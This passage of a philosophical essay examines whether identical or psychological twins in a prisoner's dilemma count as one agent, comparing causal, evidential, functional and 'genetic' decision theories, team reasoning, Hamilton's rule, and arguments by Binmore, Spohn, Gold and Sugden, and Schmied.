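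Binmore finds the same mistake in arguments about voting. In his example, a million people vote and one candidate will win by 500 votes on average. Even if an election this close happened every four years, Alice's vote would decide the result only once in 8,000 years. Some pundits tell her to count the votes of everyone who thinks as she does, since 10,000 such people could easily swing the election together. But Binmore says the others won't stay at home just because Alice does.

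In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he traces this kind of reasoning to Kant, and to his own mother, who used to ask him what would happen if everybody behaved as he did. He would silently reply, "I am not everybody; I am just me."

### A fact about the players

A defender of the twin argument can answer that the rules don't require the twins' choices to match. Suppose one twin means to cooperate but accidentally presses the button to defect. Under the rules of the psychological twin dilemma, she would receive $1,001,000 and her twin nothing. Binmore's one-player game has no such outcome, so its rules don't specify a payment for it. Similarly, two diners with identical tastes may always order the same dish, even though they are free to order different ones from the menu.

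Binmore's word "independently" can mean two things. The twins' choices are *causally* independent, because nothing that happens in one room affects the other, but they aren't *statistically* independent, because anyone who learns what one twin did can infer what the other did. If a prisoner's dilemma required statistical independence, few real pairs of players would be playing one. Two strangers who were slightly more likely to choose alike because they had attended the same lectures, for example, wouldn't be.

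The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a version of game theory that allows such correlations. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he describes situations in which each player does as well as she can, given what her own choice leads her to expect of the other player. His prisoner's dilemma pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In one family of solutions, each player cooperates with probability *x*. The other player then cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2 if she does, and with probability *x*/2 if she defects. Her two options have the same expected value:

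$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cooperate:}\quad & 2\cdot\tfrac{1+x}{2} = 1+x \\
\text{defect:}\quad & 3\cdot\tfrac{x}{2} + 1\cdot\left(1-\tfrac{x}{2}\right) = 1+x
\end{aligned}
$$

When *x* is one half, both players cooperate 37.5% of the time, both defect 37.5% of the time, and one cooperates while the other defects the remaining 25% of the time. So their choices are correlated, even though all four outcomes occur. As *x* approaches 1, the probability that both cooperate approaches 1, and each player's payoff approaches 2, which is the most either can get in any solution of this kind.

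Spohn concedes that this looks like "causal nonsense", as if each player's choice caused the other's. He answers that the choices may have a common cause. A player's choice depends on how she sees her situation, including her beliefs and desires, and something in the past may have shaped both players' views. He only sketches this defence, but it assumes nothing unusual, since two people can learn to think in the same way.

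Spohn agrees with the conclusion of the simple argument about twins but thinks the argument is incomplete. Two players who always match could both defect, so matching alone doesn't show that cooperating is rational. The argument also requires a theory on which Alice should evaluate each act by what it leads her to expect Bob to do.

This is where Spohn and Binmore really disagree. Binmore accepts that two rational players will do the same thing, but he thinks they will both defect, and that Alice should keep assuming Bob will defect while she considers cooperating. Spohn thinks she should change her expectations about Bob as she considers different acts. They can have this argument without changing any of the rules, and it is essentially the dispute between CDT and EDT.

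Binmore's criticism is more effective against GDT than against FDT, because a GDT agent ignores two outcomes that might happen, while an FDT agent with an exact psychological twin ignores only outcomes that won't happen.

### Asking what we should do

Some philosophers and economists enlarge the agent without removing any outcomes. They note that players in standard game theory each ask "What should I do?", and suggest that players can also ask "What should *we* do?" The resulting theory of *team reasoning* owes most to Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, and Susan Hurley and Natalie Gold have also developed the idea. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write out a team reasoner's argument, which in simplified form is:

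1. I am a member of this group.
2. We all identify with the group, and this is common knowledge (we all know it, all know that we all know it, and so on).
3. It is also common knowledge that we all want the group to do as well as possible by some shared measure.
4. It is common knowledge that one combination of our acts is best by that measure.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

Two players in the usual dilemma get a total of $2,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,001,000 if only one does, and $2,000 if both defect. If their shared measure is the total number of dollars, they therefore cooperate. Unlike GDT agents, they have considered the outcomes in which they act differently and rejected them as worse.

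We can see the difference by changing the payoffs. Suppose that a lone defector would get $3,000,000. Two identical agents who compare only matching acts will still cooperate and get $2,000,000 between them. Team reasoners will notice that the pair could get $3,000,000 if exactly one of them defected. Since it doesn't matter which one does, there is no single best combination, and Gold and Sugden's argument doesn't tell either player what to do. (Their definition of the prisoner's dilemma rules out payoffs like these.)

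#### Hi-Lo

Team reasoning has its clearest application in a game called Hi-Lo, which Bacharach used extensively. Two players who can't communicate each choose "high" or "low". With small sums of money, the payoffs might be:

| | Other chooses high | Other chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose high** | $2 each | nothing |
| **You choose low** | nothing | $1 each |

You should obviously choose high, but standard game theory can't explain why. Let *q* be the probability that the other player chooses high. Choosing high is worth 2*q* dollars and choosing low is worth 1 − *q*, so high is better if *q* is above one third. To work out *q*, you need to know what the other player expects you to do, which depends on what she thinks you expect her to do, and so on without end.

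If each player expects the other to choose low, each does best by choosing low. Both choosing low is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing her choice alone. Both choosing high is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each player picks high a third of the time and they average 67 cents each. Assuming that both players are rational isn't enough to determine which equilibrium they should expect.

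If the players care about each other and each wants to maximise their combined winnings, the payoffs in the table double but the same regress begins again. Team reasoners avoid it by comparing the four combinations directly. The best is for both to choose high, so each chooses high. Gold and Sugden report that the overwhelming majority of people in experiments choose high, and they find imperfect rationality an unsatisfactory explanation in such a simple game. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman 2018) makes the same complaint about how standard theory treats common-interest games in general.

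Binmore's criticism of the twin argument doesn't apply here. Team reasoners in Hi-Lo haven't ruled out any outcome or chosen an act that is worse whatever the other player does. If they are right that rational people should choose high, that is a reason to take the question "What should we do?" seriously, and it is unrelated to making people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Where the larger unit comes from

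Gold and Sugden argue that anyone who reasons about how to achieve a goal has already assumed whose goal it is and who is acting. You can treat yourself as a separate agent or as part of a group that acts together, but not both in the same piece of reasoning. The payoff table doesn't determine which you should do. This resembles the critic's view that people should settle on a conception of agency before they compare decision theories.

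For Bacharach, the answer is mostly psychological. Gold (2014) explains in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that he thinks people see a situation through a *frame*, the set of concepts they use to think about it. They can reason as a team only if their frame includes the concept "we". Players are more likely to think of this concept in games where they would otherwise settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both than some other outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is one such game, but a player who is struck by the thought that the other might double-cross her may not think of the two of them as "we". Bacharach's account could explain why some people cooperate and others don't, but it doesn't show that those who see themselves as separate agents are making a mistake.

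Sugden puts more weight on assurance than Bacharach does. On Sugden's account, someone who thinks of herself as a team member should do her part only if she has reason to be confident that the others will do theirs. Bacharach's team reasoner can act without this confidence by choosing what is best for the group, given how likely others are to identify with it.

The two accounts can give opposite advice in the usual dilemma. Cooperating costs you $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000, so it raises the pair's total by $999,000 whatever she does. If you follow Bacharach and the group's aim is to maximise the total, you should cooperate even if you are almost sure that she will defect. If she does, you get nothing and she gets $1,001,000. If you follow Sugden, you have no reason to do your part, because the team probably doesn't exist.

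Hurley comes closest to choosing the agent by its results. In 1989 she argued that we shouldn't assume the unit of agency is one person, and should instead ask which units are possible in the circumstances and which of them would be best. The critic would presumably object unless "best" meant something other than "earns the most".

Bacharach also appeals to results. Gold and Sugden report that he calls a way of reasoning valid in games if it is "success-promoting", meaning that it tends to lead to success, measured by payoffs, across a very broad class of games. Because the test is so broad, a theory built for one example is less likely to pass it. GDT agents who meet strangers reason just as CDT agents do, so they have no better answer to Hi-Lo.

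However, in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gets you more money but gets the pair less. You therefore can't use results to decide whether to think as an individual or as a team until you have decided whose results matter. Hi-Lo doesn't have this problem because the outcome that is best for the pair is also best for each player. This makes it better evidence for team reasoning than the prisoner's dilemma is.

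### When genes are the right unit

Biologists regularly count copies of a gene in different bodies together. Their reason comes from William Hamilton, who wanted to explain why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. According to *Hamilton's rule*, natural selection favours a gene for helping a relative if

$$
rB > C
$$

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *B* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is their degree of relationship, which Binmore defines as the probability that a recently mutated gene in one animal's body is also in the other's. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. If an animal has one fewer offspring so that her sister can have four more, the gene gains ½ × 4 − 1 = 1. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would give his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

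For clones, relatedness (*r*) is 1, so natural selection favors helping whenever the recipient gains more offspring than the helper loses. On the *gene's-eye view*, which Richard Dawkins made famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), only the number of copies of a gene in the next generation matters, so a copy made in a clone's body is as good as one made in the helper's own.

Binmore applies this to two birds competing for food worth 4 units of *fitness*, or reproductive success. "Doves" share the food equally, a "hawk" takes everything from a dove, and two hawks fight and end up with 1 unit each. For unrelated birds this is a prisoner's dilemma. For relatives, we add *r* times the other bird's gain to the bird's own:

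| This bird and the other | Unrelated (*r* = 0) | Siblings (*r* = ½) | Identical twins (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dove, dove | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| dove, hawk | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| hawk, dove | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| hawk, hawk | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Unrelated birds do better as hawks whatever the other bird does. A sibling does best as a hawk against a dove and as a dove against a hawk, so we should expect a mixture of the two. An identical twin does at least as well by being a dove as by being a hawk, whatever the other twin does. This is because food is worth as much to the gene whichever twin gets it, and the result doesn't depend on assuming that the twins will act alike.

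Binmore recommends this two-player calculation for people who have learned how to behave, rather than following a genetic program. If genes completely determine how nestlings behave, the calculation is even simpler. Identical twins will always do the same thing, so we need only compare two doves, who get 2 each, with two hawks, who get 1 each. Binmore describes this as a game with one player. A GDT agent reasons in exactly this way, and here the reasoning is correct, because a mutation that turned one twin into a hawk would do the same to the other. Even a causalist can accept this, since the gene is a cause of both birds' behaviour.

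Hamilton's rule also gives a familiar answer in the usual dilemma if we treat dollars as offspring. Cooperating costs the agent $1,000 and benefits her twin by $1,000,000, so the rule favours cooperating when *r* is above 0.001. An EDT agent likewise cooperates when doing so raises the probability that her twin cooperates by more than 0.001. But she cooperates because she expects to receive more money herself, while Hamilton's rule favours cooperation because of what her twin receives.

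When biologists choose the gene as their unit, it isn't because that choice makes animals cooperate. If they wanted as much cooperation as possible, they could choose the whole species, since each member of a species of doves would get a payoff of 2, and each member of a species of hawks only 1. But a hawk born among doves would get 4, and its descendants would spread until no doves were left. Binmore calls the belief that evolution favours whatever is good for the species the *group selection fallacy*. Some biologists think selection can act on groups in certain conditions, though Gold points out that team reasoning doesn't depend on whether they are right.

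Hamilton's rule weights each relative by its degree of relationship, so it doesn't require anyone to sort animals into "me" and "not me", as the genetic conception of agency does. For female ants, bees and wasps, the degree of relationship is three quarters to a full sister and one quarter to a brother. Hamilton used the high figure for sisters to explain why so many of these species have sterile workers who raise the queen's young, although biologists still argue about the details.

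Human twins don't meet the condition that makes the one-player calculation correct for nestlings, because their genes seem to have only a modest influence on whether they cooperate. A woman who cooperates because she cares how much money her twin gets doesn't have to think of her twin as herself, and she could cooperate with a friend for the same reason.

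## Grounds for a conception of agency other than its winnings

The critic who invented genetic decision theory (GDT) wants us to settle on a conception of agency before we compare decision theories. He lets us stay uncertain about what an agent is, as long as we make clear which conception we are using. But we still need some reason to prefer one conception to another, and he has ruled out winnings as that reason.

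GDT is a convenient test for any reason they might propose. Hardly anyone believes that identical twins are one agent, so a good reason should count against the genetic conception. But it shouldn't do this just by assuming that agents are algorithms, because then it couldn't help someone choosing between the algorithmic and physical conceptions.

### The right amount of detail

The critic mentions one consideration on each side. In favour of the algorithmic conception, agency may be a high-level phenomenon, and a purely physical description of a person may be too detailed to capture it. The algorithmic conception describes how she decides without describing what she is made of.

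This counts against the genetic conception, which ignores too much. Two women with the same genome can have different beliefs and desires, and we need to know a woman's beliefs and desires to explain her choices. Someone who thinks agents are living bodies can accept this objection, so it doesn't assume that agents are algorithms.

But it also doesn't show that two copies are one agent. Two printed copies of a novel contain the same text, and a reader can ignore the paper and ink, but if you burn one, you still have the other. A causalist can likewise accept that the material is irrelevant to how the psychological twins decide and still maintain that there are two of them.

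The critic argues for the physical conception on the ground that moving from physics to logic brings in difficult problems, such as *logical uncertainty*. This is uncertainty about something that follows from what you know, such as a distant digit of pi. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because the theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm needs some account of it to wonder what her own procedure will output.

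This reason doesn't exclude the genetic conception. A genome is a physical thing, so a GDT agent can compare her options without supposing that a mathematical function has a different output. If avoiding logical uncertainty were enough to justify choosing a conception, we would have to prefer the genetic conception to the algorithmic one. The physical conception doesn't avoid logical uncertainty entirely, because a CDT agent is uncertain about a logical fact whenever she wonders what a computer program will print.

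### What "my choice" means

One defender of the algorithmic conception argues that decision theory can't be made exact without it. Suppose an AI knows its own source code, *S*. The consequences of its doing *X* could then be defined as whatever follows logically from the statement "*S* outputs *X*". The consequences of a choice by a physical object are harder to define, since even a superintelligence couldn't know every physical detail of itself.

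This argument doesn't involve money, and it excludes the genetic conception, because no choice follows logically from a genome. But the AI could use an equally exact definition that refers to one machine, by imagining that an engineer overwrites the output in this machine's memory and leaves every other machine alone. An AI that evaluated its options this way would defect against its copy, so exactness alone doesn't favour the algorithmic conception.

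People also don't know their own source code, and the defender admits that this makes the approach somewhat suspect. An opponent replies that "decision" may be a vague concept. Even without a complete description of her brain or her program, an evidentialist can ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to cooperate.

Another argument starts from cases in which a choice determines who exists. In one such case, there are rooms numbered 1 to 5, and exact copies of one person sit in some of them. Each copy writes a whole number on a blackboard, and they all write the same number. A room is occupied only if its number is within one of the number they write. If they write 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied. If they would write 7, all the rooms are empty. It seems odd to identify the chooser with a person in one of the rooms if the choice determines whether that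 person exists, so we might identify the chooser with the algorithm instead.

A genome doesn't choose numbers, so this argument doesn't support the genetic conception. However, a causalist will say that anyone holding the chalk already exists, whatever she writes, and that if she writes 7, someone described the rooms wrongly. So the argument mainly persuades people who already accept that she could empty the room by writing on the board.

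### Writing on a distant whiteboard

A philosopher who rejects CDT gives a more vivid argument that you control what an exact copy of you does. You are a deterministic AI that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, put it far away, and show both of you the same things, including a room with a whiteboard. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for yourself, which gives the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

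If you write a sentence on your whiteboard, the same sentence will appear on your copy's whiteboard, even if your copy is light years away. You can write whatever you like, for any reason or none, and the boards will still match. If someone offered you $10,000,000 to make them differ, you would fail however hard you tried. The philosopher concludes that, for all practical purposes, you control both what your copy writes and which button it presses.

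He doesn't mean that you can change the past. Suppose the authorities copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday. What Monday's program would do with Friday's inputs was already fixed on Monday, but it is still up to you on Friday. In a deterministic world the future is fixed too, and he thinks people in such a world can still make choices.

His argument for control doesn't depend on the payoffs, although his conclusion that defecting is crazy does. If someone offers $10,000,000 for boards that differ, you and your copy can't earn it, though two strangers easily could. You still have the same control over your copy's board, but it now costs you money, so we can't be inferring the control from the winnings.

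The whiteboards are also evidence against the genetic conception. If an identical twin writes a random sentence, her sister will almost certainly write a different one. We can see this by looking at the boards, without assuming anything about algorithms.

Causalists will agree that the boards of exact copies match, since they can predict the copy's behaviour as well as anyone, but they will deny that this amounts to control. One reader compares the copies to two atoms in separate rooms that start with the same positions and velocities and move alike, though neither affects the other's motion. Another reader raises the usual problem with impossible suppositions, since a program that actually defects can't cooperate on the same inputs.

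The philosopher's better argument is that there is no reason to base a choice on a figure that the agent shouldn't expect. A CDT agent who is 99% sure that her copy will defect values cooperation at $10,000. But if she cooperates, her copy will too, so she should expect $1,000,000.

This is a good argument for EDT, but an evidentialist can accept it and still count two agents. The philosopher would cooperate with a copy who wore a different hat. He would even cooperate if the authorities had changed the copy's values so that it wanted to make paperclips, provided that the two choices remained strongly correlated and mutual cooperation was valuable enough. His argument supports the claim that your control extends beyond your body, but it doesn't show that everything you control is you.

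#### Uncertainty about which copy you are

Some people try to defend CDT by pointing out that a causalist who might be the predictor's simulation can one-box to benefit the real player.

The philosopher replies that she might not care about the real player. Suppose the real and simulated players each care only about themselves, and the predictor will switch off the simulation as soon as the simulated player has chosen. A CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to be either player, and is 99% sure that both will two-box. If she is simulated, she gets nothing whatever she does. If she is real, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Averaging over the two possibilities gives $5,000 for one-boxing and $5,500 for two-boxing, so she two-boxes.

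The same uncertainty doesn't help in the twin dilemma. A copy may not know which room she is in, but CDT implies that defecting will get her an extra $1,000 in either room. The philosopher can also remove the uncertainty by giving one copy a blue hat and the other a red one, and he thinks they should still cooperate.

### Beliefs about reality

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (Elias Schmied, July 2026) looks for grounds for a conception of agency in what exists. Suppose Omega, which threatens only those it expects to pay, blackmails an AI as soon as the AI comes into existence. The AI has had no time to become an agent that refuses, so the fact that such agents earn more doesn't clearly give it a reason to refuse now.

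Schmied describes three beliefs that could justify refusing even then. You might think that other realities exist, and that refusing prevents Omega from blackmailing you in them. You might think that your refusal makes the present situation impossible, so something else happened instead. Or you might think that you are an abstract computation, which determines whether Omega blackmails anyone in the real world. He sets aside the possibility that you are in a detailed simulation, because FDT is supposed to affect people's choices even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time.

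Only the belief about abstract computations concerns what an agent is. Someone who believes in other realities can think of herself as one body in each of them, and so can someone who thinks her choice determines the past think of herself as one body. These beliefs support being updateless, but a GDT agent could hold them as easily as anyone else. The belief that you are an abstract computation excludes the genetic conception, but only because it is itself the algorithmic conception.

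He suggests that FDT's defenders could have started from *computationalism*, the widespread view that minds are computations. This would give their conception of agency independent support, because philosophers have reasons for computationalism that have nothing to do with prisoner's dilemmas. They have no comparable reasons for thinking that a mind is a genome. But computationalists can still disagree about copies. One might say that a program running on two machines produces two minds, each of which makes its own choice.

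#### Models that nobody has to believe

Several commenters deny that FDT needs any such beliefs. One distinguishes using a model to make a decision from claiming that the model describes reality. You can assign probabilities to the results of a coin toss without believing that each result happens in some branch of the universe. Mathematicians can likewise discuss truths about numbers without believing in a realm where numbers exist.

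Another commenter imagines a single game of poker against an alien whom you will never meet again. Your best strategy is to roll a die to decide whether to fold, and the die says to fold. Game theorists would tell you to fold, and nobody would ask them which alternative reality this was meant to help. Schmied answers that this seems natural only because people usually play poker repeatedly. A simpler difference is that a player who randomises between folding and raising in a Nash equilibrium expects to do equally well with either, so she loses nothing on average by folding, whereas she does lose something by refusing to pay Omega after it has made the threat.

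Schmied also replies that a CDT agent imagines acts she could make real by choosing them, whereas an FDT agent has to imagine that the situation she is in never arose. He accepts that this difference is one of degree, but thinks it is very large.

The commenters are right that a model can be useful without being literally true. But this makes it harder to exclude the genetic conception, because a GDT agent can also say that she treats her twin as herself only for the purpose of choosing. We then need a reason to use one model rather than another. The commenter who separates models from reality returns to the argument from winnings, saying that FDT's way of cutting the causal graph produces better results than CDT's, which may be true.

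### Loyalty to a past self

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, by Schmied, tries to keep FDT's advice without the unusual beliefs. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. Schmied therefore proposes committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. He calls this the *great commitment* and describes it as a psychological change, a stronger version of resolving at night to get up early.

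Someone who has made the great commitment pays the driver who rescued her from the desert. She gains nothing by paying, but she can't bring herself to betray her past self. Schmied also rewrites MacAskill's bomb problem so that the safe box costs her a few hours of cleaning up glitter instead of $100. She still takes the box with the bomb. On this view, burning to death is an irrational act that follows from a sensible commitment. (Some readers said they would keep a commitment that cost them a few hundred dollars, but not this one.)

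A person who is loyal to her past self can think of herself as one body throughout. Such loyalty counts against the genetic conception, because one twin's resolution doesn't bind her sister. It doesn't support the algorithmic conception either, since the appeal to loyalty is meant to make that conception unnecessary.

How much of FDT's advice this lets her follow depends on when she commits herself. Yudkowsky replied to Schmied that a CDT agent who commits herself in this way follows "Son-of-CDT", which differs from FDT. If she commits herself to cooperating before a machine copies her, both copies inherit the commitment. If she first thinks of it after the copying, she can no longer affect the other copy, and by CDT's standards the commitment would only lose her $1,000. An FDT agent would cooperate in both cases.

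Schmied answers that nobody has been predicting people closely enough for this to matter in practice. This is reasonable for ordinary life, but the psychological twins already exist when their dilemma begins. In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, he accepts that cooperating with similar agents is a separate issue. Cooperation there requires EDT, or a version of CDT in which you imagine the other player's output changing with yours, and loyalty to your past self doesn't determine which theory to use.

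In the same discussion, Wei Dai objects to conceding that we should force our future selves to be irrational. He would first like to rule out a more elegant account, on which we should always do what is rational. Like MacAskill, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran would judge acts and decision algorithms separately. Replying to Schmied, he says CDT identifies the rational act and FDT the rational algorithm. If he is right, we can evaluate algorithms without believing that we are algorithms. Yudkowsky thinks this misdescribes FDT, which takes the agent's algorithm as given and compares only its possible outputs.

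Schmied doesn't accept his own proposal, because he thinks nobody can avoid metaphysics in the end. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his introduction to the series, describes another post in which he argues that the metaphysics FDT needs is true.

### Whom or what the agent cares about

Perhaps people who disagree about the twins really disagree about what matters. Commenting on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Wei Dai recalls that his original version of updateless decision theory described a program that cares about what happens in other programs and mathematical structures. He allowed that we might care about such structures even if they don't physically exist. Someone could then pay in the counterfactual mugging because she cares about what happens if the coin lands heads, without believing that there is a world where it did. Schmied considers this a formal trick. He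 doubts you would care about something unless you felt it was real in some way.

One reader of the critic's original argument applies this idea to the twins. He would ask whom we should care about instead of what an agent is. A prisoner cooperates with her twin if she cares about her family and defects if she doesn't. The reader sees FDT as advice for groups, such as couples, families, nations or all of humanity.

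Caring about the other player can make you cooperate, but it is different from regarding her as yourself. If you care about her enough, you should cooperate even when you know she will defect, whereas an FDT agent that cares only about its own money would defect. Telling the twins to care about each other also changes the payoffs instead of explaining what they should do given the original ones.

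Care does not exclude the genetic conception either. Some people care especially about an identical twin, and someone could in principle care equally about everyone who shared her genome, or about everyone wearing a hat. Without some account of what people ought to care about, any group could count as one agent.

A defender of updateless decision theory gives care a more precise role. He thinks an agent is a collection of parts and decisions that serve a common purpose, just as a shark's skin helps it glide through the water and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Good advice to an agent shouldn't make its decisions work against one another. In one version of this principle, an agent conflicts with itself if a different combination of choices would be better according to the preferences behind at least one of its decisions and no worse according to those behind any other.

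On this view, what you care about also determines how updateless you should be. You can refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging if you care only about the world in which the coin landed tails, but you should pay if you care about both possible results from the start. The defender says he hasn't worked out all the details.

A common purpose is a better criterion than care alone. It excludes the genetic conception because identical twins can have conflicting aims. It also doesn't assume the algorithmic conception, since two very different programs can serve the same purpose, as skin and teeth do.

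However, it seems to make the psychological twins two agents. Each wants money for herself, so their aims are alike but not shared, as with two bidders who want the same painting. Someone could reply that the twins' decisions conflict, because both would do better by cooperating. But a conflict is a fault only if the decisions belong to one agent, which is the question we are trying to answer. If we count the twins as one agent because they would both earn more, we are choosing the conception by its winnings.
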